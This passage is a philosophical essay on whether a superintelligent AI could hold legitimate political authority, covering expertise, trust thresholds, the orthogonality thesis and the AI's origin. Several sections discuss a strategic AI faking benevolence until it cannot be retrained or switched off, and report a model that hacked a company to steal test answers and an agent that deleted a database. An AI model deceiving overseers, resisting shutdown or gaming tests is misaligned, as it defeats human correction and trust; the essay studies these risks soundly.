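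Making the true expert perfect lowers the break-even point by only about three percentage points, so people would need to recognise a superintelligence almost as reliably as they would a less able expert. The quality of existing decisions has a much larger effect. A parliament that was right 80 per cent of the time would need to pick the true expert 80 per cent of the time to break even.

These figures treat all mistakes as equally bad. Viehoff notes that reliability also depends on how large a decision-maker's mistakes are. If a false expert's mistakes did three times as much harm as anyone else's, the citizen in the original example would need to choose correctly about 85 per cent of the time.

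### Agreeing on who the expert is

A government needs authority over most of the people in its territory, so Viehoff adds a convergence condition: most citizens must have reason to obey the same expert. Convergence may be easy for technical skills. People who cannot make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, and people who disagree about medicine can see which doctor's patients recover. But political decisions also require moral judgment, such as how to balance the interests of the young against those of the old. Citizens can check an expert's moral record only against their own considered views. Those views differ, so different citizens will pick different experts.

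A third AI always gives the answer that a particular citizen would have given. It is therefore correct 60 per cent of the time, but the citizen, judging by the same views, marks every answer correct. The true expert agrees with the citizen only about 59 per cent of the time, if their mistakes are unrelated. The citizen will choose the third AI and end up no better off than before. A neighbour with different views will choose a different AI, one that gives answers matching those views.

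Viehoff allows that people can sometimes tell that someone else decides better than they do. Someone who makes hasty decisions may find, after thinking them over, that a friend's first answer was usually right, and then has good reason to follow the friend when time is short. A superintelligence could build a similar record by giving quick verdicts that citizens later came to share. But it would be very persuasive, so citizens would need to reflect without its help. Otherwise, they could not tell whether it had been right or had merely convinced them.

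Citizens could look at how a decision-maker reasons instead of what it decides. They might agree that an AI is unbiased, or that it considers all the evidence. Viehoff replies that easily seen traits are usually too common to single out one ruler. People can assess the rarer traits that would single one out, such as an unusual sensitivity to moral considerations, only by using their own moral judgment.

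People might also obey an expert without knowing that expertise is why they should, as young children obey their parents. Suppose an AI does decide best, but citizens obey it only because the constitution names it. Whoever controls the AI could benefit from replacing it with a worse system under the same name. The citizens would see no reason to stop obeying, because they never knew that the AI's competence was why they should obey. Viehoff thinks such arrangements are unlikely to stay beneficial, because the people in power have little incentive to correct them and usually no one else can.

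Viehoff calls this the non-compensation argument. Obedience is supposed to make up for citizens' poor judgment, but it cannot do so if they have to use the same poor judgment to choose whom to obey. He acknowledges that the argument depends on what people and societies are actually like. If a country's citizens agreed on what a budget was for, a superintelligence could pass his test much more easily. Even in a divided country, an AI could have limited authority over the means to a goal that citizens had already set. He compares this to a chief scientist whose orders people should follow because they have voted to reduce the spread of a disease.

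### What people would have to know

Raz also required that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. How much they need to inquire depends on how much is at stake. He compared following an authority to using a technical device, because people still use their own judgment to decide whether to rely on it. The comparison fits an AI well, but being free to decide whether to rely on a device gives little protection to people who can't tell whether it works.

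Kirby (2017) points out in *The Service Conception* that Raz's writings support two readings of this requirement. On one, an AI has authority only over people who believe, on reliable grounds, that it qualifies. On the other, its authority depends on the facts and can bind even people who have false beliefs about it. Viehoff takes a position between these. He asks whether people can reliably identify the expert, so citizens who could do so but refuse to look would still have a duty to obey.

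Placani gives three reasons to doubt that anyone could know that Raz's conditions are met. The first is that people can act as if something were true without believing it. Scientists often work with a theory they don't believe. Similarly, she argues, a citizen who would do better by obeying an AI has reason to act *as if* it had authority, but not necessarily to believe that it does. Raz could answer that having authority normally consists in meeting his conditions, so anyone who knew that an AI met them would know that it had authority. This answer is weaker in cases where, as he conceded, meeting the conditions is not enough.

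Her other two doubts are harder to answer. Citizens may have no common scale for comparing getting a budget right with deciding it themselves. Raz admitted that it may then be undetermined whether they are subject to authority at all, and a more intelligent AI would not provide such a scale. Placani also objects that Raz never fully explains "right reason", the standard by which an authority is supposed to do better. People with different values and traditions will understand it differently. Those who obey a directive also set aside the considerations behind it, so it is harder for them to notice if the authority begins to do worse.

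Placani criticises Raz's requirement that people be able to know who has authority. Viehoff's condition is comparative, so a citizen could meet it while remaining quite uncertain. In the example, a 54 per cent chance of picking the true expert would make obedience slightly better than deciding alone, though hardly anyone would call that knowledge.

### Proofs, forecasts and policies

In mathematics, people can use an AI's superior ability without judging the AI, because a program can check a proof written in Lean even if finding it took extraordinary skill. Humans cannot read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Williams reported that independent mathematicians nevertheless confirmed it the day after Alpöge announced it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program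 works, but they can do both without trusting the AI.

A proof's validity does not depend on how often its author has been right. If only 20 per cent of an AI's proofs were right, mathematicians could run them all through a proof checker and keep the ones that passed. They would not accept even a superintelligence's proof as it stood if it failed the check. Because their confidence comes from the checking, accepting a theorem this way is not obedience to the AI, and it is barely even deference.

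Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, so people who rely on one have to trust the forecaster, but they can base that trust on the forecaster's earlier forecasts. In contests such as those on the website Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1. A forecaster who gave a 90 per cent chance to an event that happened gets a penalty of 0.01, while one who gave it 60 per cent gets 0.16. Citizens with opposing politics can accept the same scores, so a contest can satisfy Viehoff's convergence condition on the questions it covers.

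Even a short record can be informative. Suppose the citizen in the example cannot tell the true expert from the false one and picks an AI at random. If events prove its first answer right, the chance that it is the true expert rises from 50 to 83 per cent, well above the break-even point. After three correct answers in a row, the chance is 99 per cent. Recognising an expert is therefore not especially difficult when events show whether its answers were right. But a strong record shows only that the AI is good at questions like those it has already answered.

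Most policy decisions get no such mark. Suppose parliament passes the AI's budget and unemployment falls from 8 to 5 per cent. Supporters credit the budget, while opponents say unemployment would have fallen to 4 per cent under parliament's own plan. No one can observe what would have happened under that plan. Economists can estimate it, but their estimates depend on assumptions the two sides may dispute.

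Governments can narrow this gap for some policies. They could introduce the AI's job-training scheme in a randomly chosen half of the country's districts and compare the results with the other half. After enough such trials, citizens would have good evidence about whether the AI designed better training schemes than officials did. But a country cannot try out a currency or a war in half its districts, and the full effects of a pension reform may take decades to appear.

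A budget contains questions of all these kinds. A program can check whether its figures add up and whether it obeys a legal limit on debt. Parliament can later compare its forecast of tax receipts with the actual receipts. Trials can test some of its spending programmes. The AI could earn trust on each of these separately, and parliament would have little reason to redo the work. But these checks would not show that the AI had chosen the right overall plan or aims, so they would not meet Viehoff's condition for authority over the whole budget.

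People might accept a superintelligence's authority even if they couldn't tell whether it decides better, since an AI can have de facto authority over people who have misjudged its ability. Citizens impressed by its proofs and forecasts could easily conclude that it must also be right about pensions. They would then accept its authority because they believed it made better decisions, although they had only seen that it was better at mathematics and forecasting.

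The AI's forecasts would not show whether it decides better, either. Parliament could ask it to predict unemployment under each of two budgets and then pass the one with the lower figure. People could later check the forecast for that budget, but not the forecast for the one Parliament rejected. An AI that wanted a particular budget to pass could therefore exaggerate unemployment under the other one without getting any checkable forecast wrong.

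## Trust in a superintelligence's goals

A parliament might find that an AI's forecasts had been right for decades and still not know what the AI was trying to achieve when it recommended a budget. People would therefore have good reason to obey it only if they had grounds for trusting its goals as well as its judgment.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person. From a review of earlier research, Mayer and his colleagues concluded that three qualities explain most of what makes someone trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles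 which that person finds acceptable. They note that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* lists similar reasons for believing a speaker: intelligence, good character and goodwill.

A person can have any of these qualities without the others. Mayer and his co-authors give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. Someone who knows the profession well could help, but may not bother to. An expert known to be honest may still have no attachment to the employee, and if the employee confides a mistake, might use that information in whatever way suits the company. A superintelligence would have ability by definition, but it would not necessarily be benevolent or have principles that people would accept.

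Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Shoppers can rely on a shopkeeper's desire for profit to keep poison out of the food, even if they think he cares nothing for them. To trust him, they must depend on his good will. Kant's neighbours only relied on him when they set their clocks by his regular habits, so if he had overslept they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Cogley objects that trust must involve more than reliance on good will, since a swindler relies on his victims' good will without trusting them. The objection doesn't undermine Baier's distinction, which requires only that trust involve *at least* a belief in good will.

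A parliament could rely on an AI without trusting it, as long as the parliament could switch it off. Whatever its goals were, the AI would have a reason to behave well to keep running. But that reason would disappear once the AI was powerful enough to prevent people from switching it off. People who gave a superintelligence lasting authority would then depend only on its good will.

A machine might not need feelings to be benevolent. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that an artificial system could model what people want and give their goals weight for their own sake when it decides what to do. This kind of benevolence depends on the AI's goals, and people could be wrong about whether an AI has it.

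### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as axes at right angles on a graph. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. There are some exceptions, such as a mind that badly wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis and suggests that a chess computer wouldn't start feeding the hungry just because it got better at chess.

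The opposing view is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and do it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that warnings about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that an AI could escape human control relies on general intelligence like a person's but greater, while the claim that it could have any goal relies only on skill at finding means to a goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it was a poor way to spend a life, so a greater general intelligence should be able to do the same.

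In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung replies that an AI could have the ability to reconsider its goal but no motive to change it. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would see that giving up this goal would lead to fewer paperclips. It might write excellent papers on ethics without caring about their conclusions. Humans do change their goals, but Dung suggests that their most basic ones, such as breathing and eating, stay fixed. He adds that AI systems may differ from humans in this respect.

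This reply assumes that the AI starts with a definite final goal. Petersen (2016) disputes this in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or nobody is left to use it. Programmers could not answer all such questions in advance, so the AI would have to work out what its goal was by making its aims and beliefs fit together. Petersen thinks ethical reasoning could enter at this point. People seem to learn better final goals in much the same way, as Scrooge does when he comes to value warmth over money.

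Petersen's argument applies even better to an AI ruler than to a paperclip maker, since "govern the country well" leaves far more unspecified than "make paperclips". But an AI might make its aims consistent without making them good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, for example, imagined a Caligula whose aims are perfectly consistent and who seeks as much suffering as possible. Petersen concludes only that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom thinks.

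Railton suggests another reason for optimism, which is that sensitivity to ethical considerations may be so closely tied to general intelligence that it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. Psychopaths, for example, have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes for themselves. Manipulative people can do well by exploiting a community that shares knowledge, but Railton thinks they are poor at building one. This evidence is suggestive about humans, who need one another to learn, but an AI that had already learned from everything human communities had written down might have less need for good relations with them.

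A more ambitious argument combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, people can know them, and nobody can sincerely judge that an act is right without being motivated to do it. If all three are true, a superintelligence would know the moral truth and be motivated to act on it. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. Only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the claim about motivation, while 45 per cent rejected or leaned against it.

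Even if all three claims are true, the argument fails. The claim about motivation concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If an AI said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, someone who accepts the claim would conclude that the AI had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it would still have killed everyone. Bostrom makes the related point that an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral facts fully.

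The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals an AI could possibly have, but a parliament would need to know how likely those goals were. Dung notes that even if the thesis were true, an AI could be very likely to have good goals.

### How much trust would be enough

Suppose that rule by a benevolent AI would be worth *G* to the citizens, rule by a hostile one *B*, and human rule *H*. "Hostile" here covers any AI whose goals lead it to harm people, including one that is merely indifferent to them. If *p* is the probability that the AI is benevolent, accepting its rule is worth *pG* + (1 − *p*)*B* on average. This is more than *H* when

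*p* > (*H* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*).

Suppose human rule is worth 2, benevolent AI rule 10 and hostile AI rule −10. AI rule then has the higher expected value only if the probability that the AI is benevolent is above 12/20, or 60 per cent. If the AI is powerful enough to make the good outcome worth 100 and the bad one −1,000, that threshold rises to 1,002/1,100, or about 91 per cent.

| Situation | *G* | *B* | *H* | Threshold |
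|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | −10 | 2 | 60% |
| More powerful AI, with harm growing faster than benefit | 100 | −1,000 | 2 | 91% |
| More powerful AI, with harm and benefit both ten times larger | 100 | −100 | 2 | 51% |
| Parliament can take power back before much harm is done | 10 | −2 | 2 | 33% |
| Parliament already governs better by using the AI's advice | 10 | −10 | 6 | 80% |

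Greater intelligence raises the threshold only when the possible loss, *H* − *B*, grows by a larger factor than the possible gain, *G* − *H*. This seems likely in the early stages, because an AI could become able to destroy a country before it could make the country many times better off. But harm may have a limit. If *B* is already −1,000, representing the death of everyone, and further intelligence raises *G* from 100 to 1,000, the threshold falls from 91 to about 50 per cent.

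The last two rows of the table matter more for a real parliament, because it could influence both numbers. Keeping the power to dismiss the AI lowers the threshold by making acceptance much less risky, provided the AI cannot defeat that safeguard. Good advice that parliament can check raises the threshold, because citizens who already have most of the benefit of the AI's intelligence gain less by obeying it.

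Under the formula, a gamble is worth its average outcome, but a country might reasonably refuse to risk its survival even at favourable odds. The formula also shows only when accepting an AI's rule would be beneficial. An AI could pass the threshold and still have no right to rule, and some objections would remain even if everyone were certain that it was benevolent.

### What good behaviour can show

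Mayer and his co-authors expected people to learn about someone's benevolence by dealing with them over time. This works less well if the other party has a reason to fake benevolence and is good at it. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, including staying in existence and keeping their final goals unchanged. An AI that wanted to make paperclips, and expected people to retrain it if they found out, would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer retrain it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing its plan.

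Bayes' rule gives the effect of good behaviour on a person's confidence. Suppose a citizen thinks it equally likely that an AI is benevolent or strategic, meaning that it has harmful goals and hides them when that is useful. The AI then completes a year without doing anything wrong. A benevolent AI would certainly do this, and a strategic one would do it 90 per cent of the time. The probability that the AI is benevolent is now

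0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 53%.

This is below even the 60 per cent threshold. If a strategic AI would keep a clean record only 10 per cent of the time, a clean record over the same year raises the citizen's confidence to 91 per cent. The results differ only because of how well a strategic AI can imitate a benevolent one, and a more intelligent AI would imitate it better.

How much a longer record helps depends on whether a strategic AI has a separate chance of giving itself away each year. If that chance were 10 per cent, four clean years would take the citizen's confidence past the 60 per cent threshold and 23 years past the 91 per cent one. But perhaps nine out of ten strategic AIs are patient enough to behave well until they have power, and the tenth gives itself away in the first year. Twenty more clean years would then leave the citizen's confidence at 53 per cent.

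Bad behaviour can be much more informative than good behaviour. If a benevolent AI would never secretly copy itself to another computer, one such act would prove that the AI was not benevolent. The inference is less clear if a benevolent AI can make honest mistakes. A benevolent but clumsy AI might have an 80 per cent chance of keeping a clean record for a year. If a strategic AI had a 90 per cent chance, a clean year would lower a citizen's confidence that the AI was benevolent from 50 to 47 per cent.

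### Evidence from present-day models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they therefore absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. A model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would gather the relevant facts and make a plan. Nothing in its training, except perhaps discussions of Bostrom's example, would then lead it to turn living tissue into paperclips.

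*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports a small test in which a language model was told to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It was then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused, explaining that a cure was meant to save lives and prevent suffering. This is good evidence that such models don't interpret instructions as absurdly literally as the machines in some thought experiments do, but it is weak evidence about their goals, because a strategic system would have given the same answer.

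Human writing also records a lot of cheating, and after training models to imitate that writing, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for some results and not others. Dung describes game-playing systems that found ways to collect points without playing the game as intended, in some cases by moving in circles indefinitely. The unreleased OpenAI model that hacked another company to steal the answers to its test also pursued a high score by means its developers did not want, but with far more skill. The agent that deleted a company's database and backups is a more ambiguous case, because carelessness would explain the deletion as well as a bad goal would. Neither incident shows that a model was hostile to people, but the theft does show that a capable model can pursue a goal in ways that ignore people's interests.

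Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), cite growing evidence that more capable models agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mostly to developers' safety training and testing, and note that capable models that never had this training, or had it removed, do not show the same agreement. Citizens therefore have some reason to expect a more intelligent model to behave better while developers keep up the safety training and testing, but little reason to expect it from intelligence alone.

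### Inspection and outside assessors

An AI's behaviour is weak evidence of its goals because the AI can choose how to behave to influence observers. Researchers also look inside models for patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts or plans. These would be harder for an AI to fake than a year of good conduct, at least if it did not know what the researchers were looking for.

Suppose an inspection clears every benevolent AI and catches 80 per cent of strategic ones. A citizen who was 53 per cent confident after the clean year would be 85 per cent confident after the AI passed, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. But no test of a superintelligence has a known success rate, and it would be hard to establish one without superintelligences whose goals people already knew. *Machines learning values* (2020), also by Petersen, describes determining a system's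 values from its physical or computational structure as an unsolved philosophical problem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also says that harmful goals remain difficult to detect despite recent advances.

If an outside assessor with an equally good but independent test also cleared the AI, the citizen's confidence would rise from 85 to 97 per cent. An assessor using the developer's method would wrongly clear the same AIs, so its agreement would add almost nothing. Such an assessor could still find mistakes that the developer had overlooked or, because of the developer's interests, preferred not to report. Citizens who could not follow the technical work would have to trust the assessors, but the assessors would be people, whose motives and records others could investigate.

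Reliable inspection might also change how an AI behaved. Bostrom suggests that an agent could gain by actually adopting the goal of keeping its promises and letting others verify this, because they would then be willing to make deals with it. An AI would have less to gain from adopting that goal if others could never verify it.

### Whether people would wait for the evidence

Many people may not ask for any of this before they trust an AI. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants to test whether people infer morality from intelligence. In one, 353 people in Britain read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, whose intelligence was high or low. The researchers told them to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were.

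Participants expected the more intelligent agent to understand morality better, which is reasonable. They also expected it to be more motivated to avoid harm, help others and be fair, which does not follow from the definition they had just read. Expected motivation predicted their trust better than expected understanding did. In another study, participants read that a breakthrough had suddenly made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. This improved their view of OmegaAI's morality more than their view of Tom's.

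The participants were not simply naive about AI. In one study, a description of high intelligence made OmegaAI seem more trustworthy but no less dangerous. They were also rating an imaginary system on a seven-point scale, and had nothing to lose if they were wrong. Still, the results remove one obstacle to a superintelligence's de facto authority. People who saw that it was brilliant might assume that it meant well, which is a premise that the argument for obeying it needs but leaves out.

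The same inference can seem natural to experts. Dung's summary of his paper mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's argument that few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, though Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception. This may be evidence that intelligence and decency are correlated in humans, but the correlation may not hold for an AI, which may lack the body, childhood and need for company that humans share.

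### Benevolent towards whom

Mayer and his co-authors describe a manager who provides for one employee at the expense of others. That employee may have a reason to trust the manager, although they might wonder how long the favour will last. The other employees have no such reason. A government faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, because money it spends on pensions cannot go to schools.

The threshold can therefore differ from one citizen to the next. If a benevolent AI moved money from the old to the young because it would do more good there, a young worker might get 10 under its rule and a pensioner 1. With *H* and *B* still at 2 and −10, the worker's threshold is 60 per cent. The pensioner's is 109 per cent, which means that the pensioner would do worse by accepting the AI's rule even if its benevolence were certain. The pensioner might still accept it out of fairness.

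One proposed solution is to have the AI pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would all want if they knew more and had longer to think. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises this for treating every moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding or too little thought. Giving everyone the AI's forecasts would probably settle some disagreements about a budget, but a pensioner and a student who agreed on every forecast could still want to spend the money differently.

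*Against Coercion* (2026) points out that if objective moral truths exist and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow those truths whether or not its designers approve, and will have a duty to disobey people who demand otherwise. Such an AI might conclude that a rich country should give up a third of its income to help poorer ones, or put future generations ahead of its current citizens. The AI would be good, but it would not have the special attachment to the people it governed that Mayer and his co-authors call benevolence. They could correctly believe that the AI was moral and still expect to lose by obeying it.

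An AI's good will towards people also doesn't settle how much it may do for them. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and repaints it. Even if the babysitter means well, this betrays the parents' trust because it goes beyond what they entrusted to the babysitter. An AI with authority over the budget would likewise betray citizens' trust if it began to arrange their marriages for their own good.

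People with conflicting interests may find it easier to agree on rules for an AI than on whom it should favour. They could require it to stay within the powers they gave it, count each person's welfare equally and tell the truth about its reasons. They would then depend more on its integrity than on its benevolence towards any of them. But integrity in this sense requires following principles that the people who trust the AI accept, and a pensioner may not accept that equal concern for everyone justifies a smaller pension.

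## Why it matters who built it, or whether anyone did

Suppose a country's finance ministry and a hostile neighbour's army each build an AI, and both AIs propose the same budget to the country's parliament. Most members would hesitate over the neighbour's AI. An AI's origin is how it came to exist and to have its goals, that is, who built it, for whom, and how far anyone chose the result. Members who take origin into account might be reasoning well, or they might only be prejudiced against foreigners.

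### Five origins

A superintelligence could come from the state whose people it would govern, a rival state, a company, or a joint project of several countries. It could also be self-emergent, meaning that its abilities or goals arose without anyone designing them.

| Origin | What it suggests about the AI's goals | Whose interests it may serve | Who answers for it | Who authorised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
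| Own state | Officials probably tried to fit them to law and policy | The public's, or those of the party in power | Ministers, to voters and courts | Parliament, if it voted for the project |
| Rival state | They may conflict with citizens' interests | The rival government's | Nobody whom these citizens can dismiss | Only the rival government |
| Company | Developers aimed at a product people would pay for | The owners' and customers' | Executives, to shareholders, regulators and courts | Nobody, unless a government licensed or appointed it |
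| Joint international project | They are a compromise between the members | The members', especially the largest funders' | A board, to the member governments | Member governments, by treaty |
| Self-emergent | Very little | Possibly nobody's | Perhaps whoever ran the computers | Nobody |

An AI built in one's own country is reassuring only while the state can overrule the people who run the project. An official who controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore ministers, judges and even the army. Opposition supporters might have more to fear from their own government's AI than from a foreign one.

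A company answers to the courts for the harm it causes, and its customers can leave. But if its AI wrote a national budget, the AI would be setting the company's own taxes and the salaries of the officials who regulate it. The researcher Carl Shulman, in a 2024 interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines someone asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI. If ChatGPT recommends rules that favour OpenAI, the person has reason to doubt the answer, however clever the model is.

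No single member could easily control a joint project for its own purposes. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes one proposal, a "CERN for AI" that could run the most advanced systems. Member states would fund it together, as European countries fund the CERN physics laboratory. But voters may find it hard to influence a board that answers to thirty governments.

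Sargent and his colleagues asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". People who distrusted every option would have chosen it, though the researchers treat it as having no opinion. Among the other answers, partnerships between countries and partnerships between government and business were the most popular, ahead of the US government and private firms. Yet 72 per cent had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. Another American poll, Fathom's *AI Governance*, found a narrower preference for international coordination over full US control of advanced AI, by 49 to 41 per cent.

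### Three senses of "self-emergent"

Developers cannot fully foresee what an AI will be able to do. They trained early language models only to predict the next word of a text, and found that the models could also translate and do simple arithmetic. An AI with unplanned abilities may still have the goals its developers wanted.

Training can also produce goals that nobody chose. The OpenAI model that stole the answers to its test may have acquired the goal of getting a high score by any means. OpenAI's staff chose the test and the rewards, but presumably none of them wanted the model to have that goal.

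Finally, other AIs might do most of the work of building a system, and they, rather than a person, would then have chosen its goals. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said the leading companies are trying to have AI models design their successors as soon as possible. He thinks this race is absurd because today's models are untrustworthy. A model with a harmful goal could pass it on to its successors, and after several generations it might be very hard to trace the goal to any human decision.

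The difference between an AI that someone built and one that emerged is a matter of degree. Developers choose a language model's training text and the behaviour to reward, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits. They don't write its goals into it line by line. Similarly, a dog breeder decides which dogs to mate and gets roughly the temperament he wanted, along with some traits he didn't ask for. So even an AI that a finance ministry built to its own specification would have goals that the ministry only partly chose.

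Even an AI whose goals nobody chose would still run on someone's computers, and someone would have decided to switch it on. A court could hold that person responsible for harm the AI did, much as a court might hold the owner of an escaped tiger responsible even though the owner did not choose the tiger's instincts.

### Whether origin matters if the goals are good

Penicillin comes from a mould that got into a laboratory dish by accident, and doctors prescribe it because it works. An AI that aimed at citizens' good and knew how to achieve it would write the same budget whether a ministry, an enemy or nobody had built the AI. On this view, rejecting the budget because of the AI's origin is a mistake in reasoning.

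The objection assumes that people already know the AI's goals are good. Unlike penicillin, a superintelligence could behave well during a trial in order to do harm later. When people cannot inspect an AI's goals reliably, what they know about its makers is evidence about those goals. Suppose citizens think there is an 80 per cent chance that the ministry's AI is benevolent and a 20 per cent chance that the neighbour's is. Both AIs then pass an inspection that clears every benevolent AI and catches 80 per cent of harmful ones. Their confidence in the ministry's AI rises to 95 per cent, but their confidence in the neighbour's rises only to 56 per cent, below the 60 per cent threshold in the earlier example.

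If the inspection caught 999 out of every 1,000 harmful AIs, the citizens would be more than 99 per cent confident in both, and origin would hardly matter as evidence. The objection is therefore strongest when inspection is nearly perfect. Even then, the result would go out of date if the makers could still alter the AI.

Authorisation is a separate issue. Suppose one country's parliament votes to put an AI in charge of its budget, and hackers install an exact copy in another country's treasury. The two AIs have the same goals and write equally good budgets, but only the first received its powers from anyone entitled to give them. Hobbes, who traced mastery to consent, would say that the hackers' copy had no authority, but on Raz's service conception the two could have equal authority if people did equally well by obeying them. Whether origin would still matter after a perfect inspection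 therefore depends partly on which theory of authority is right.

Medieval Italy offers a rough test of whether people care about authorisation. In the 1160s, the emperor Frederick Barbarossa put his own officials in charge of several northern cities, some of them with the title of podestà. The cities formed a league and fought him, and in 1183 they won the right to choose their own magistrates. In the following decades, many of them chose to be governed by an outsider, whom they also called a podestà. The cities had other grievances against the emperor, including heavy taxes, but they were evidently willing to be ruled by an outsider they had chosen.

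On this reply, it matters who appoints an AI, and that is not always who built it. A parliament could properly vote to appoint a foreign AI, and a finance ministry could build one that parliament had never agreed to. Still, the builders decide which systems parliament can choose from, and a vote means less if members know nothing about the chosen system's goals.

### A ruler who is nobody's instrument

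The Italian cities hired outsiders as magistrates because their leading families were competing for power and none wanted a magistrate from another. A stranger without relatives in the city was less likely to be working for any of them. The same reasoning is the best argument for trusting a self-emergent AI more than one that somebody built. If no state or company had chosen its goals, Chinese and American citizens might each accept it more readily than the other country's system.

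Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, suggests that people may also take unprogrammed behaviour as a sign of authenticity. In a survey by the organisation, 58.3 per cent of respondents said that unprompted questions would be convincing evidence that an AI was conscious, compared with 36.5 per cent for statements of empathy. But people can believe that an AI is conscious without trusting it to govern.

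In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau described an ideal lawgiver with the detachment that an AI nobody built might have. He wrote that finding the best rules for a society would take "a superior intelligence beholding all the passions of men without experiencing any of them". Its happiness would not depend on ours, but it would be willing to concern itself with ours. An AI without a maker might well be independent of us in this way. But lacking a maker would not lead it to care about human happiness, and an AI with a goal unrelated to people, such as counting grains of sand, would be just as detached.

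Rousseau also thought that the lawgiver should not rule the people he writes laws for, and he praised Lycurgus for giving up his throne before giving Sparta its laws. The lawgiver's proposals become law only if the people freely vote for them. The difficulty, he thought, was that ordinary people cannot follow the lawgiver's reasoning, so lawgivers had often claimed that their laws came from the gods. An AI could win votes in a similar way if people were too impressed by its intelligence to ask for reasons they could understand.

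The Italian cities gave their outsider power but limited it carefully. A podestà usually served for six months or a year and swore to uphold the city's statutes. Many cities restricted his dealings with local people, and some forbade him even to dine with them. At the end of his term he had to stay while auditors examined his conduct and heard complaints, and the city could fine him. The economic historian Avner Greif argues that in Genoa the podestà had enough soldiers to tip the balance in a fight between clans, but too few to take the city for himself.

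These precautions did not always work. Ezzelino da Romano served as podestà of Verona in the 1220s and later ruled it as a tyrant for more than twenty years. They also relied on facts about a podestà that would not be true of a self-emergent superintelligence. A podestà had a home city, where people knew his family and record, and he usually hoped for another post, so a bad audit could hurt him. Parliament could appoint an AI for one year, but the limit would have little effect if nobody could remove the AI when the year ended.

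If an AI ruler has real power, the lack of a maker therefore seems to be a reason to trust it less. People who know who built an AI can guess which way it may be biased and look for that bias, but a goal that nobody chose could be almost anything. A self-emergent AI also might not stay independent, since whoever owned its computers might learn to control it. Its independence would be more useful in an adviser, because parliament could compare its recommendations with those of AIs whose makers were known.

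### Capable systems that people distrust

Governments already refuse to use capable AI because of where it comes from. In February 2025, Australia banned the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from government devices. It was concerned about how much data they collected and about the Chinese government's power to demand it. Taiwan barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek, and Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. These decisions were mostly about what would happen to the data, so officials could have made them even if they had thought the model itself was well-meaning.

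The US government has also distrusted a domestic company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred customers from using Claude to run lethal autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans en masse. In February 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. The next month he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for it. In August, a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation, under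 a different law, unlawful.

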